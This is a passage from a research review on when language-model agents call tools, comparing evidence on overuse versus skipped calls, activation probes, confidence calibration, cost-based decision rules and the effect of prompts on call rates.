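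Predicting whether the tool would help was harder. The same measure reached only 69% for GPT-OSS-120B and was lower for the other models. Wu and colleagues explain that whether a model needs the tool depends only on the model and the question, while whether the tool helps also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. Adding a description of the tool to the prompt did not consistently improve the predictions.

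When the need probe controlled tool calls instead of the model, Mistral's score on the entity task rose from 0.70 to 0.79 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.72 to 0.76. The probe triggered searches on more than 70% of entities for both models. GPT-OSS-120B matched its forced-search score while making 28% fewer searches. For Gemma on GSM-Hard, the probe cut the call rate from 94% to 29%, and the score rose from 0.56 to 0.59.

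The probe lowered scores on other tasks. On the chained multiplications, it cut GPT-OSS-120B's call rate from 61% to 4%, and accuracy fell from 100% to 91%. On GSM-Hard, it made Mistral call the calculator more often, and the score dropped from 0.51 to 0.43 because Mistral uses the calculator badly, and detecting the need for a tool works only if the tool then helps.

Wu and colleagues also compared the two under a limit on the number of calls, and the probe usually did better. This comparison favours the probe because it ranks all the questions before using any calls, while the model's own calls count in the order it makes them until the limit is reached. An agent that receives questions one at a time could not rank them in advance.

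### The case that overuse is the commoner fault

The strongest evidence of systematic overuse comes from *To Call or Not to Call: Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents*. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six small models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on the When2Call benchmark. The models called a tool on 92% to 99% of the questions that required one, but held back on only 2% to 42% of the questions where they should have.

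Overall, the six models called a tool on between 55% and 91% of questions, although only about 35% required it. To explain this, Shi and colleagues looked for patterns in the activations that accompany calling and others that accompany holding back. They subtracted the average strength of the second set from that of the first to get a margin, *m*, and fitted the formula

probability of a call = σ(β*m* + β₀),

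where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the decision depended only on the balance between the two sets of patterns, β₀ would be zero and a model would call half the time when they were equally strong. For all six models β₀ was positive. Qwen3.5-4B had a fitted probability of 89% at the balance point, so it needed clearly stronger signals against a call before it would hold back.

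The size of this bias depends on how one measures the patterns. When Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis for Qwen3.5-4B with different settings, the 89% figure varied from 74% to 94%. Across the six models, the bias had the same direction in 34 of 36 settings. They also found it in a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had not been trained to follow instructions, so instruction training cannot be its only source.

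*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which the fixed text of an agent's prompt pushes the model towards calling a tool and the meaning of the request can then suppress that call.

These findings are weaker evidence about recall than they seem. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, holding back means asking the user for missing details. In their example, a user asks for music without specifying the song or the device, and the model makes a call anyway. Calling a tool prematurely is a real fault, but it doesn't show that models look up things they already know. A model could make this error constantly and still answer questions about solvents from recall.

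Other work finds that models call tools when they don't need to. *SMART* (2025) trained agents to rely more on their own knowledge and reported better performance with fewer unnecessary calls. Li, Wang and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* that agents on long tasks often make excessive, low-quality calls that slow them down and worsen their results. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) finds that models can drop many calls with little loss, and *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) trains models to skip redundant ones.

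Wu and colleagues add evidence that models take little account of cost. They gave the models an imaginary budget of $10,000 and a price for each search. Most searched less as the price rose but still overspent. When the models had to work out for themselves how many searches they could still afford, none kept to the budget.

### The argument for calling only when necessary

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) turn the concern about overuse into a rule in *Position: Agent Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary*. They call a tool call "epistemically necessary" when the agent cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. For example, if an agent is asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers and knows the answer, it should give it rather than search for each composer in turn.

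Under this rule, the agent estimates the probability that it can solve the task without a tool. It answers directly if the estimate is at least a threshold, α, and calls a tool otherwise.

They also argue that every task demands a minimum amount of effort, which an agent can divide between its own reasoning and outside tools but cannot avoid. An agent that overuses tools, handing over tasks it could solve itself, wastes time and will get no better at those tasks.

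The claim about minimum effort is true by definition, since Wang and colleagues define the minimum as the least effort that any successful approach requires. It doesn't show that a search takes as much effort as it saves. The claim about development applies only to a model that learns from its own attempts, as during training. Answering chemistry questions from recall won't make a deployed model with fixed parameters better at chemistry. Wang and colleagues themselves describe a model's reasoning ability as relatively stable after its initial training.

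They also allow for more tool use than their title suggests. The threshold α can vary with tolerance for risk, so a cautious developer could set it at 0.999 and have the agent look up nearly everything. They acknowledge that an agent that overestimates its ability will make up answers, and they say their position suits settings where the main concern is efficient use of knowledge and the growth of intelligence. It may not suit a laboratory whose main concern is avoiding accidents.

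The rule is hard to apply in practice because it works only if the model has a fair idea of how likely it is to be right, and the self-reports that Wu and colleagues collected were unreliable. Like Wu and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues find both missed and unnecessary calls.

### When one error costs more than the other

Which error is commoner matters less when one of them is far more expensive. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper about agents that work with images, treats a tool call as a question about the value of information: a call is worth making if the expected gain exceeds its cost. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* on its own and *q* with the tool, a wrong answer costs *L*, and a call costs *c*. The model should then call when

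(*q* − *p*) × *L* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* < *q* − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 97% of the time from recall and 99% of the time with a database, and each lookup counts as a loss of 1 unit. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 20 units, as it might in a pub quiz, a lookup is worthwhile only when *p*, the model's accuracy from recall, is below 94%, so the model should answer from recall. If a wrong answer to the same question would lead someone to heat a flammable solvent near a flame, and we count that as a loss of 10,000 units, the threshold rises to 98.99% and the model should look it up, even though it would very probably have been right from recall.

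The same reasoning applies to GPT-OSS-120B's searches through Perplexity. Left to choose, it missed 94 useful searches and made 65 useless ones. Had it always searched, it would have missed none and made 327 useless ones. If a missed search costs *k* times as much as a useless one, always searching is better when 94*k* + 65 > 327, which means when *k* is above about 2.8. A skipped hazard check that leads to an injury costs far more than three unnecessary lookups. (The sum treats a useless search as merely wasteful, though some of the 327 would have made the answer worse.)

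Studies that try to reduce overuse should therefore also report how many required calls the model misses. Shi and colleagues shifted the models' activations to cancel the bias they had measured. Qwen3.5-9B then correctly held back on 55% of questions, up from 38%, and its overall accuracy rose by five points. Its call accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.7%, which they call negligible, although the model missed more than twice as many required calls. An instruction to ask before acting when details are missing had a much larger effect. With it, Ministral-3-8B held back correctly 87% of the time, up from 42%, but made only 36% of the required calls, down from 92%. Either change might be worth making for a music player but could be dangerous for a tool that checks whether two chemicals react.

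*Before Agents Decide* (2026) proposes a different standard from Wang and colleagues' rule. An agent should judge whether its evidence is adequate for the decision before it answers or acts. The paper compares this to turning a Rubik's Cube to see a hidden face, which can't be worked out by thinking about the visible one. In a laboratory, for example, a model may know a solvent's hazards but not what is already in the flask.

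The serious consequences of a wrong answer are a reason to call a tool only if the tool improves the answer. If *q* is lower than *p*, as for Llama-3.2-3B and its calculator, the left side of the inequality is negative, and a higher *L* makes the call a worse choice. A search for a chemical's trade name could fail as the search for "Sky Blue" did, and return accurate information about a different product.

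## Do models skip tools because they are overconfident?

Overconfidence probably causes some skipped calls, but there is little evidence that it causes most of them. Models often overestimate how likely they are to be right, but the number of calls they make is only weakly related to their accuracy. In several small models, researchers can also predict from the activations that a question needs a tool, even when the model doesn't call one.

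These observations correspond to two explanations. The first is that the model is overconfident. It overestimates its own accuracy, so it answers a question it will probably get wrong. The second is what Cheng and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap", in which the model's activations indicate that it needs a tool but the model doesn't call one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction using the psychological terms monitoring (assessing one's own thinking) and control (using that assessment to decide what to do next).

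Overconfidence and a knowing-doing gap can produce identical logs. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions about obscure solvents right without a database. An overconfident model might estimate its chance of being right at 90% and answer from recall. A model with a knowing-doing gap also answers from recall, even though its activations indicate that the question is difficult.

If overconfidence is the cause, models should skip tools mainly where they are confident and wrong, and call them more often where they are less confident. A more accurate estimate of their own ability should also reduce skipping. If the cause is a knowing-doing gap, models should skip tools even where their activations clearly indicate a need, and a more accurate estimate should make little difference. Software that reads the activations and triggers the tool itself should then recover many of the missed calls.

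### Evidence of overconfidence

The overconfidence explanation predates most tool-calling agents. *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to answer factual questions and state whether they were certain. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4 was certain 81% of the time and right 49% of the time. It was certain but wrong on 36.7% of the questions, and uncertain but right on 4.6%. The weakest model, Vicuna-7B, was certain 97% of the time and right 26% of the time.

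Ni and colleagues propose a harness that retrieves documents only when the model reports that it is uncertain, so it misses a retrieval whenever the model is confident and wrong. GPT-4 reported being certain about 72% of the answers it got wrong, and would have received no documents for those. Overconfidence causes skipping in this design because the harness uses the model's stated certainty to decide whether to retrieve. An agent that makes its own tool calls may not base them on that certainty.

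The researchers also put documents in the prompt and found that models relied on them less when the models had expressed more certainty. Reliance was still high at every level of certainty, even when the researchers had replaced the right answer in the documents with "Tom". This experiment tested how models use information in the prompt, not whether they look for more.

Stated certainty also depends heavily on the prompt. When Ni and colleagues warned LLaMA2 that it would be punished for being certain and wrong, it reported uncertainty on 69% of questions, up from 17%. When they challenged its answers, the share was 97%. Statements that change this much are unlikely to reflect a stable estimate. All five models date from 2023, so the rates themselves are mainly of historical interest.

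### Do calls fall as ability rises?

In a later paper, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measure ability much more precisely. They have a model attempt each maths problem 1,024 times without tools, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and record the share it gets right. The margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points, compared with about 31 for ten attempts. They then run each problem eight times with an optional Python interpreter, which runs code the model writes, and count the calls. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

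One finding fits overconfidence. Some models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3, often made no tool calls on problems that they solved less than 20% of the time without tools. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models mistakenly treat such problems as solved.

The overall pattern does not fit overconfidence, because tool calls did not fall as unaided accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem on the problems it solved more than 90% of the time, more than on those it rarely solved. An overconfident model should call tools too rarely in general, but if its estimate of its own accuracy rises and falls with its actual accuracy, it should still call them more often on hard problems than on easy ones. A flat call rate means either that the estimate is unrelated to accuracy or that calls do not depend on the estimate.

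Zeng and colleagues argue that models misjudge the limits of their own knowledge and so call tools for problems they could solve alone. But they infer this misjudgement from the tool calls and do not separately measure the model's estimate of what it knows. A model that called Python out of habit, regardless of that estimate, would produce much the same results.

The 1,024 answers to each problem generally disagreed more where accuracy was lower, so they contained a sign that the model was unreliable. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would be a clear case of confident error. The disagreement is visible only when one compares many runs.

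The finding about missing calls also needs some caution. In a separate breakdown of GSM8K, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.92 calls per problem on harder problems, which it solved 8% of the time on average, and 0.56 on easier ones. Both results can be true if the model makes several calls on some hard problems and none on others, but an average doesn't show how often it skips the tool. The 0.56 is also hard to reconcile with the 2.2 calls that the paper reports elsewhere for easy problems.

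Some models did adjust their tool use to difficulty. On AIME, Gemini 3 averaged 3.8 calls on harder problems and 1.9 on easier ones. Under the benefit definition, skipping a call on a very hard problem may make no difference. Qwen3-8B gained most from Python on problems it solved 20% to 40% of the time without it. It gained less on problems it almost never solved, perhaps because it didn't know what to compute.

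Training can change how often a model calls tools without changing the model's estimates about itself. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right, so extra calls carried no penalty, and its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports a related mismatch, in which models ask for help that is certain to lower their score. A model that acted on an accurate estimate of the benefit would not ask for help in that case.

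Confidence has some influence on what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) analyses 11,000 trials on factual questions, in which the instructions included a threshold that varied between trials. It reports how well different pieces of information predicted the model's behaviour, using a measure of fit called pseudo-R², where 0 means the information doesn't help. The threshold alone gave a fit of 0.11. Adding the difficulty of the question raised it to 0.14, while adding the model's confidence instead raised it to 0.24. Confidence was a better predictor than difficulty, but much of the behaviour remained unexplained. An explicit threshold may also lead a model to use its confidence in a way that an ordinary task prompt does not.

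### How often Cheng and colleagues' models skipped needed calls

Cheng and colleagues look for a model's need for a tool in its activations instead of inferring it from behaviour. They test four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems with an optional calculator, and on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, with optional web search. The arithmetic ranges from 21 + 59 to 867 × 671 and sums of up to 39 one-digit numbers. They use the ten-run test, which counts a tool call as needed if even one of the ten answers is wrong.

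The table converts their counts to skip rates and adds the share of the remaining questions on which the model called the tool anyway.

| Task and model | Needed calls | Skip rate | Called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-8B | 578 | 24% | 45% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | 834 | 70% | 15% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,623 | 74% | 14% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-3B | 2,085 | 75% | 31% |
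| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B | 215 | 68% | 18% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3-4B | 256 | 60% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 228 | 57% | 21% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 222 | 74% | 17% |

On arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B skipped 1,204 of the 1,623 calculator calls it needed, while Qwen3-8B skipped only 140 of 578. Qwen3-8B used the calculator freely but skipped two thirds of the searches it needed, so a general reluctance to call tools can't explain its behaviour. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator slightly more often on problems it could reliably solve (31%) than on those it couldn't (25%).

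The strictness of the ten-run test may account for some of these skips. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with five runs, which labels fewer problems as needing the calculator. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number falls by about 270. Even if all of those had been skips, removing them would leave a skip rate of about 69%, so the test's strictness matters little for this model. For Qwen3-8B, the number falls by about 170, which is more than its 140 skips, so the strictness could account for all of its skipping on arithmetic.

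### What the probes measure

At each layer, a model represents every token of its input as a long list of numbers, *h*. Cheng and colleagues train a need probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability that a tool is needed = σ(**w**ₙ · *h* + *b*),

where σ is the logistic function, **w**ₙ is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts a need. A call probe has the same form, but its weights, **w**꜀, predict whether the model will actually call the tool. The researchers train both on 70% of the questions and test them on the rest.

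The probes' scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. If half the questions need a tool and a probe makes both kinds of error equally often, a score of 0.4 means the probe is right 70% of the time.

On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers of most models. On TruthfulQA, it did so in far fewer places, mainly near the end of the question in the Llama models. Cheng and colleagues point out that longer arithmetic expressions are harder, so their difficulty is visible in the text, while the wording of a factual question gives little indication of whether the model can answer it. The call probe did well on both tasks.

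They then compare the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If the model simply called a tool whenever it detected a need for one, the directions should be similar. They are partly similar in some middle layers of the Qwen models, but the similarity drops close to zero in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model selects the first token of its reply. The researchers ran the same test on Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, and found similarities at that point of −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

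To see why this matters, suppose the activations move by an amount *k* in the need direction. The call probe's score becomes

**w**꜀ · (*h* + *k***w**ₙ) + *b*꜀ = **w**꜀ · *h* + *b*꜀ + *k*(**w**꜀ · **w**ₙ).

When the directions are at right angles, the last term is zero, so a stronger need signal leaves the call score unchanged.

The near-zero cosine similarity between the two probes is weaker evidence than it appears. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016, so any two unrelated probes would be expected to score near zero. In that model's arithmetic results, needing a tool and calling one were also only weakly correlated (about 0.15), so probes that predict them would probably point in different directions whatever the mechanism. Activations also vary more in some directions than in others,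 so two probes at right angles can still give correlated readings.

### Where the errors arise

For each question given to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Cheng and colleagues also compare whether a tool was needed, whether the need probe predicted so from the last token at the last layer, and whether the model called the tool. They attribute an error to recognition if the probe's prediction was wrong and the model acted in line with it, and to the step between recognition and action if the prediction was right and the model did the opposite. Most errors were of the second type in both models and on both tasks.

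Many of the errors occurred on questions where the probe's reading was close to 0% or 100%, so a weak signal doesn't explain them.

To test whether the signal was useful, the researchers used the probe to decide when to call the tool. When the probe predicted a need, the software forced the token that starts a tool call, and otherwise it blocked that token. The table gives the mismatch, which combines skips and needless calls, on questions that were not in the probe's training data. For comparison, the last column gives the mismatch of a model that never called the tool, calculated from the full set of questions.

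| Model and task | Model decides | Probe decides | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The largest drop, for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, is the least informative about skipping, because that model called the calculator needlessly so often that removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic is a better test. If that model had never called the calculator, its mismatch would have been about 41%, so the probe must have recovered many missed calls to reach 14.8%. Even if all the remaining errors were skips, the skip rate would be about 36%, roughly half its original value.

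On Llama's arithmetic problems, 14.8% of decisions about tool use were wrong when the probe made them, compared with 37.8% when the model did. The probe must therefore have been right in at least 61% of the cases the model got wrong (23 of 37.8 percentage points). On TruthfulQA, the minimum from the same calculation is only 35% for Qwen3-8B and 45% for Llama-3.1-8B. The case for a knowing-doing gap is therefore weaker on factual questions, which resemble a chemical lookup more closely than arithmetic does.

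The test measures whether a model's tool calls matched its need for them, not whether its final answers improved. Wu and colleagues found that letting a need probe decide when to call the calculator could lower the score of a model that used the calculator badly.

Another experiment shows that the call direction affects whether the model calls a tool. Cheng and colleagues took questions on which the model had skipped a needed call and pushed its activations in the call direction. Llama-3.1-8B then made the call on 100% of the arithmetic problems and 98.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, and Qwen3-8B did so on 100% and 66.2%. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* likewise finds that the decision passes through a compact "tool-call vector" shared across prompts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about the need direction remains correlational.

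### Does a readable signal mean that the model knows?

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, or that isn't about the model. The length of a sum, for instance, is present in the activations and predicts whether a small model will get the sum wrong. A probe that detected only long sums would do fairly well at predicting when the model needs a tool, but the model would not have assessed its own ability. This could partly explain why Cheng and colleagues' probes did better on arithmetic than on TruthfulQA.

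In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find an even wider gap between what a probe detects and what the model does, which they call the "lazy agent" failure. Their benchmark mixes requests that need a tool with requests that don't, across mathematics, coding, search and translation. When one request of each kind was picked at random, a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the higher score to the one that needed a tool 99.96% of the time. Yet the model called a tool on only 11.5% of the requests that needed one, and on 14.6% of those that didn't.

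The labels in this study follow the designer's definition of need, so a probe could score almost perfectly by recognising the type of request, such as a translation. The probe did nearly as well (99.94%) on an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but that model never called a tool, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that it lacked the ability to do so. A near-perfect probe score is therefore not enough to show that a model that skipped a tool could have called it.

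The format probably accounts for some of the missed calls. The harness counted a call only if the reply contained a specific function-call tag, and it stopped each reply at 128 tokens, so a model that began by explaining its method could be cut off before making a call. Without a system message, Qwen2.5-1.5B made no calls. Gurram's experiments showed how much the call rate of a larger Qwen2.5 model can depend on the format. The type of task also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model called a tool on 99.9% of the translation requests that needed one, but on only 21% of the search requests.

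Wang, Zhou and colleagues then used the probe to adjust the activations once, before the model began its reply. They added a direction associated with requests that need tools when the probe detected a need, and subtracted it when the probe detected none. Qwen2.5-1.5B's call rate on requests that needed a tool rose from 11.5% to 35.4%, and its needless calls fell from 14.6% to 5.2%. When they added the direction to every request, needless calls rose to 50%. With the probe-guided adjustment, the model still skipped about 65% of the calls it needed, so failing to recognize which requests need a tool was not the only obstacle.

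Models can also have trouble putting the signal into words. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that a probe can detect the need for a tool even in models that fail to identify it through written reasoning, and the self-reports that Wu and colleagues collected were unreliable. Cheng and colleagues asked their four models, before they worked on each question, whether a tool was necessary, "yes" or "no". The answers predicted actual need much less accurately than the probes did, with Matthews correlations of 0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic and −0.04 to 0.19 on TruthfulQA for the three models that gave a measurable result.

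The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, said it did not need search for any of the 817 TruthfulQA questions, although it needed search for 228 of them by the ten-run test. Consistent with that judgement, it then made no searches. This looks like overconfidence. When the model was not asked to judge its need first, it searched on 220 of the questions.

Asking for a judgement changed the model's tool calls on 18% to 49% of questions, depending on the model and the task. Cheng and colleagues argue that users don't ordinarily ask for one, so these results may not represent normal use. A model that has answered "no" is also likely to stay consistent with that answer. The same model can therefore seem overconfident when it must state a judgement first, but seem to have a knowing-doing gap when it goes straight to the task.

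Overconfidence may not explain every skip. For example, Mistral Small's refusals in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* don't necessarily mean that it overestimated its knowledge.

A more direct test of the knowing-doing gap would be to change the model's internal signal that it needs a tool and see whether its tool calls change. If strengthening the signal left the calls unchanged while the model could still make calls normally, that would be better evidence of a gap than the angle between two probes. Cheng and colleagues consider this test uninformative because no output reliably shows what the model represents internally, but the tool calls themselves are observable.

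### When search makes a model more confident

Confidence may affect whether a model calls a tool, but a tool call can also change the model's confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare Qwen2.5-3B in three conditions: without tools, with a prompt that lets it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outcomes) in using that tool. They average the model's stated confidence in its answers to questions it got wrong in all three conditions. HotpotQA questions require several facts, and MATH-500 contains mathematics problems.

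| Tool and question set | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Python, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Python, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, even though it raised overall accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 34.3% with prompting and 43.1% after training. Python made the model less confident. The differences between the no-tool and trained conditions were statistically significant.

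Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the tools return. Search results are noisy and may appear to support a wrong answer, while a Python interpreter returns a definite result or an error message that can expose a mistake. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the two tools were used with different questions and different training. It also covers only one small model, which was already highly confident in its wrong answers without tools.

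The researchers then trained three small models with a reward for both correct answers and accurate confidence. In one version, a correct answer always earned at least 1 point, however low the stated confidence, and a wrong answer earned at most 0, with a larger penalty for higher confidence. The model therefore couldn't earn more by reporting low confidence in a wrong answer than by giving a right one. This kind of training reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 68% compared with earlier methods. Better confidence estimates would reduce skipping only to the extent that the model uses them to decide when to call a tool.

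Higher confidence after a search could matter most in tasks that need several lookups. An agent checking a solvent's hazards might find a page about a similarly named product, become more confident in the wrong figure, and so skip the second lookup that would have corrected it. This is a prediction, because Xuan and colleagues measured the model's confidence in its final answers but not whether it searched again.

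## How do prompts change the rate of tool calls?

A prompt can greatly raise or lower a model's rate of tool calls. In the software company Vercel's own test, reported in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, one added instruction raised the share of cases in which a coding agent opened its documentation from 44% to more than 95%. Asking models to use tools sparingly lowers the rate, but some models then also skip calls on problems they can almost never solve without tools.

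No prompt wording tested so far has been shown to eliminate skipped tool calls. The effects also vary so much between models that an instruction that reduces skips in one may have no effect in another, or may increase them.

### Asking models to use tools less

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, has the broadest comparison of prompts. It introduces When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 simulated environments, each with its own tools. Six environments involve computation, six involve factual knowledge, and six involve following a procedure step by step, such as working out what a program will print.

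Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy task might be to add 20 + 20 or name the capital of France. A hard one might be to multiply two numbers in the billions, or to give the year of a treaty that the researchers invented, which no model can have learned in training. The test set has 2,250 single-step tasks from fifteen environments and 450 three-step tasks from the other three, where each step uses the result of the previous one.

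Without tools, the six models tested solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. The hard tasks therefore mostly need a tool, but a call on an "easy" task is sometimes useful too. A few of the paper's sample answers are wrong. For example, its coded word NWTPYE decodes to CLIENT, not CIPHER. But the best models score about 94%, so errors in the answer key can't be common.

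Sun and colleagues compare five prompts. One describes tool use as mandatory, one sets no requirement, and the other three ask the model to use tools "only if necessary", to use them sparingly because they are expensive, or not to use them at all. The tools stay available under every prompt, so the model can call them even when told not to.

Under the neutral prompt, the models each made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone. A model can call a tool several times on one task, so an average above one call per task doesn't mean that it called a tool on every task.

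The table gives the average change from the neutral prompt across the six models. The last two columns convert the researchers' measure, accuracy lost per call saved, into extra wrong answers for every 100 calls saved. The bottom row shows the researchers' own remedy, which uses a probe.

| Prompt or method | Change in calls per easy task | Change in calls per hard task | Extra errors per 100 calls saved, easy | Extra errors per 100 calls saved, hard |
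|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.09 | −0.04 | 3.5 | 44.4 |
| Use sparingly | −0.55 | −0.35 | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| Do not use tools | −0.72 | −0.69 | 25.2 | 60.4 |
| Probe | −0.66 | −0.24 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Sun and colleagues' conclusion that prompts cut calls indiscriminately is a little too strong for the "sparingly" prompt, which cut more calls on easy tasks than on hard ones. But each call it cut on a hard task lowered accuracy almost three times as much as one cut on an easy task. This is partly due to how the tasks were built, because a model that skips the tool on a hard task has little chance of getting the answer any other way.

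Including "only if necessary" in the prompt hardly changed the rate of tool calls. For most models, the phrase seems to restate the default, which may help explain why several models in Wu and colleagues' study searched for nearly everything under a similar instruction.

The effect differed between model families, which the averages don't show. Under the "sparingly" prompt, Qwen3-4B gave 42 more wrong answers on hard tasks for every 100 calls it cut. Llama-3.3-70B cut its calls from 4,377 to 3,431, and its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.2%. It had been making almost two calls per task, so many of the dropped calls may have been repeats.

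Telling a model not to use tools didn't reliably stop it from calling them. Qwen3-32B still made 451 calls on the single-step tasks. On the chained tasks, Llama-3.1-8B made 639 calls when told to use no tools, slightly more than the 595 it made when told to use them sparingly.

### Asking the model to reason first

Having a model think about whether it needs a tool before it acts can lower its accuracy. Sun and colleagues added this step to each of the five prompts. Under the neutral prompt, accuracy on the single-step tasks fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. Both models described a tool call but never issued a valid one.

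Llama-3.3-70B went from 4,377 calls to none. It also made none when the prompt combined the reasoning step with mandatory tool use, so it is unlikely that the model had judged tools unnecessary. More probably, once it had begun its reply in ordinary prose, it failed to switch to the structured format that a call requires. Its accuracy was lower when tools were mandatory (42.4%) than when they were forbidden (54.8%), perhaps because it spent its reply planning a call when tools were mandatory but at least attempted an answer when they were forbidden.

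The Qwen3 models still called tools when they reasoned first, but they made 38% to 71% fewer calls on the chained tasks. Accuracy changed by about two percentage points or less for the three larger models. For the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 55.7% with less than a third of the original calls.

Another study seems to contradict the Llama result. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one Qwen3 model, the orchestrator, plans the work and delegates it to three helpers that search the web, write code and read files. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that often require several tools, the 8-billion-parameter orchestrator answered 12.7% correctly with its thinking mode off and 23.0% with it on.

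Żywot and colleagues report that with thinking turned off, the orchestrator often settled on a plausible guess from memory without checking it. They support this with selected transcripts and don't count how often it happened. But they also found that thinking reduced tool calls on GAIA, from an average of 2.7 per question to 1.1. Some of the calls it removed were useless. In one transcript, the orchestrator without thinking called a nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row, while the version with thinking found the answer with one web search.

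Thinking also caused new skips. In one case the orchestrator tried to do a computation in its reasoning instead of using the code tool, and got it wrong. The version without thinking had used the tool correctly. In another case the orchestrator reasoned that an online document would be inaccessible and gave up without searching. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, calls fell from 72 to 5 while accuracy rose from 42.4% to 58.6%, so most of the missing calls there did no visible harm.

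The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because both find that Qwen3 models call tools less often when they reason first. Tool calls collapsed only in the Llama models, and Żywot and colleagues tested no Llama model. Qwen3 models also have a trained thinking mode, whereas the When2Tool prompt asks for reasoning in words. The orchestrator writes its plan in an initial turn and receives it again in a new prompt at each later step, so a long plan is less likely to replace the call.

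The tasks also differ. A single-step task requires little planning beyond deciding whether to call the tool, while a GAIA question may require the model to find a person, then a paper, then a figure in that paper. Planning helps on such questions because stopping at the first guess hurts accuracy. Letting the Llama models reason in one turn and call the tool in the next would show how much of their collapse comes from the format.

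### Using a probe instead of a prompt

Sun and colleagues get better results by using the model's activations to predict whether it needs a tool. They had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed. They trained a probe to predict that label from the activations just before the reply begins. In pairs of test tasks where only one needed a tool, the probe gave that task the higher score 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

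In Probe&Prefill, the harness writes the opening words of the model's reply. If the probe's estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. Moving the threshold changes the number of calls gradually, which a handful of fixed prompts can't do.

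At a threshold of 0.5, the method cut calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Results again varied widely between models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 83.1% to 88.3% with a third fewer calls. Llama-3.1-8B, which often ignored the inserted sentence, dropped from 79.5% to 69.7%, although the plain "sparingly" prompt had slightly improved its score.

Using the probe can also add missing calls. On the chained tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 985 calls and got 62.4% right under the neutral prompt, compared with 1,789 calls and 80.3% right with the probe. The prompt that made tools mandatory achieved much of that gain without the probe, bringing the same model to 77.8%. Llama-3.1-8B, however, got only 42.4% right with that prompt, compared with 60.2% with the probe.

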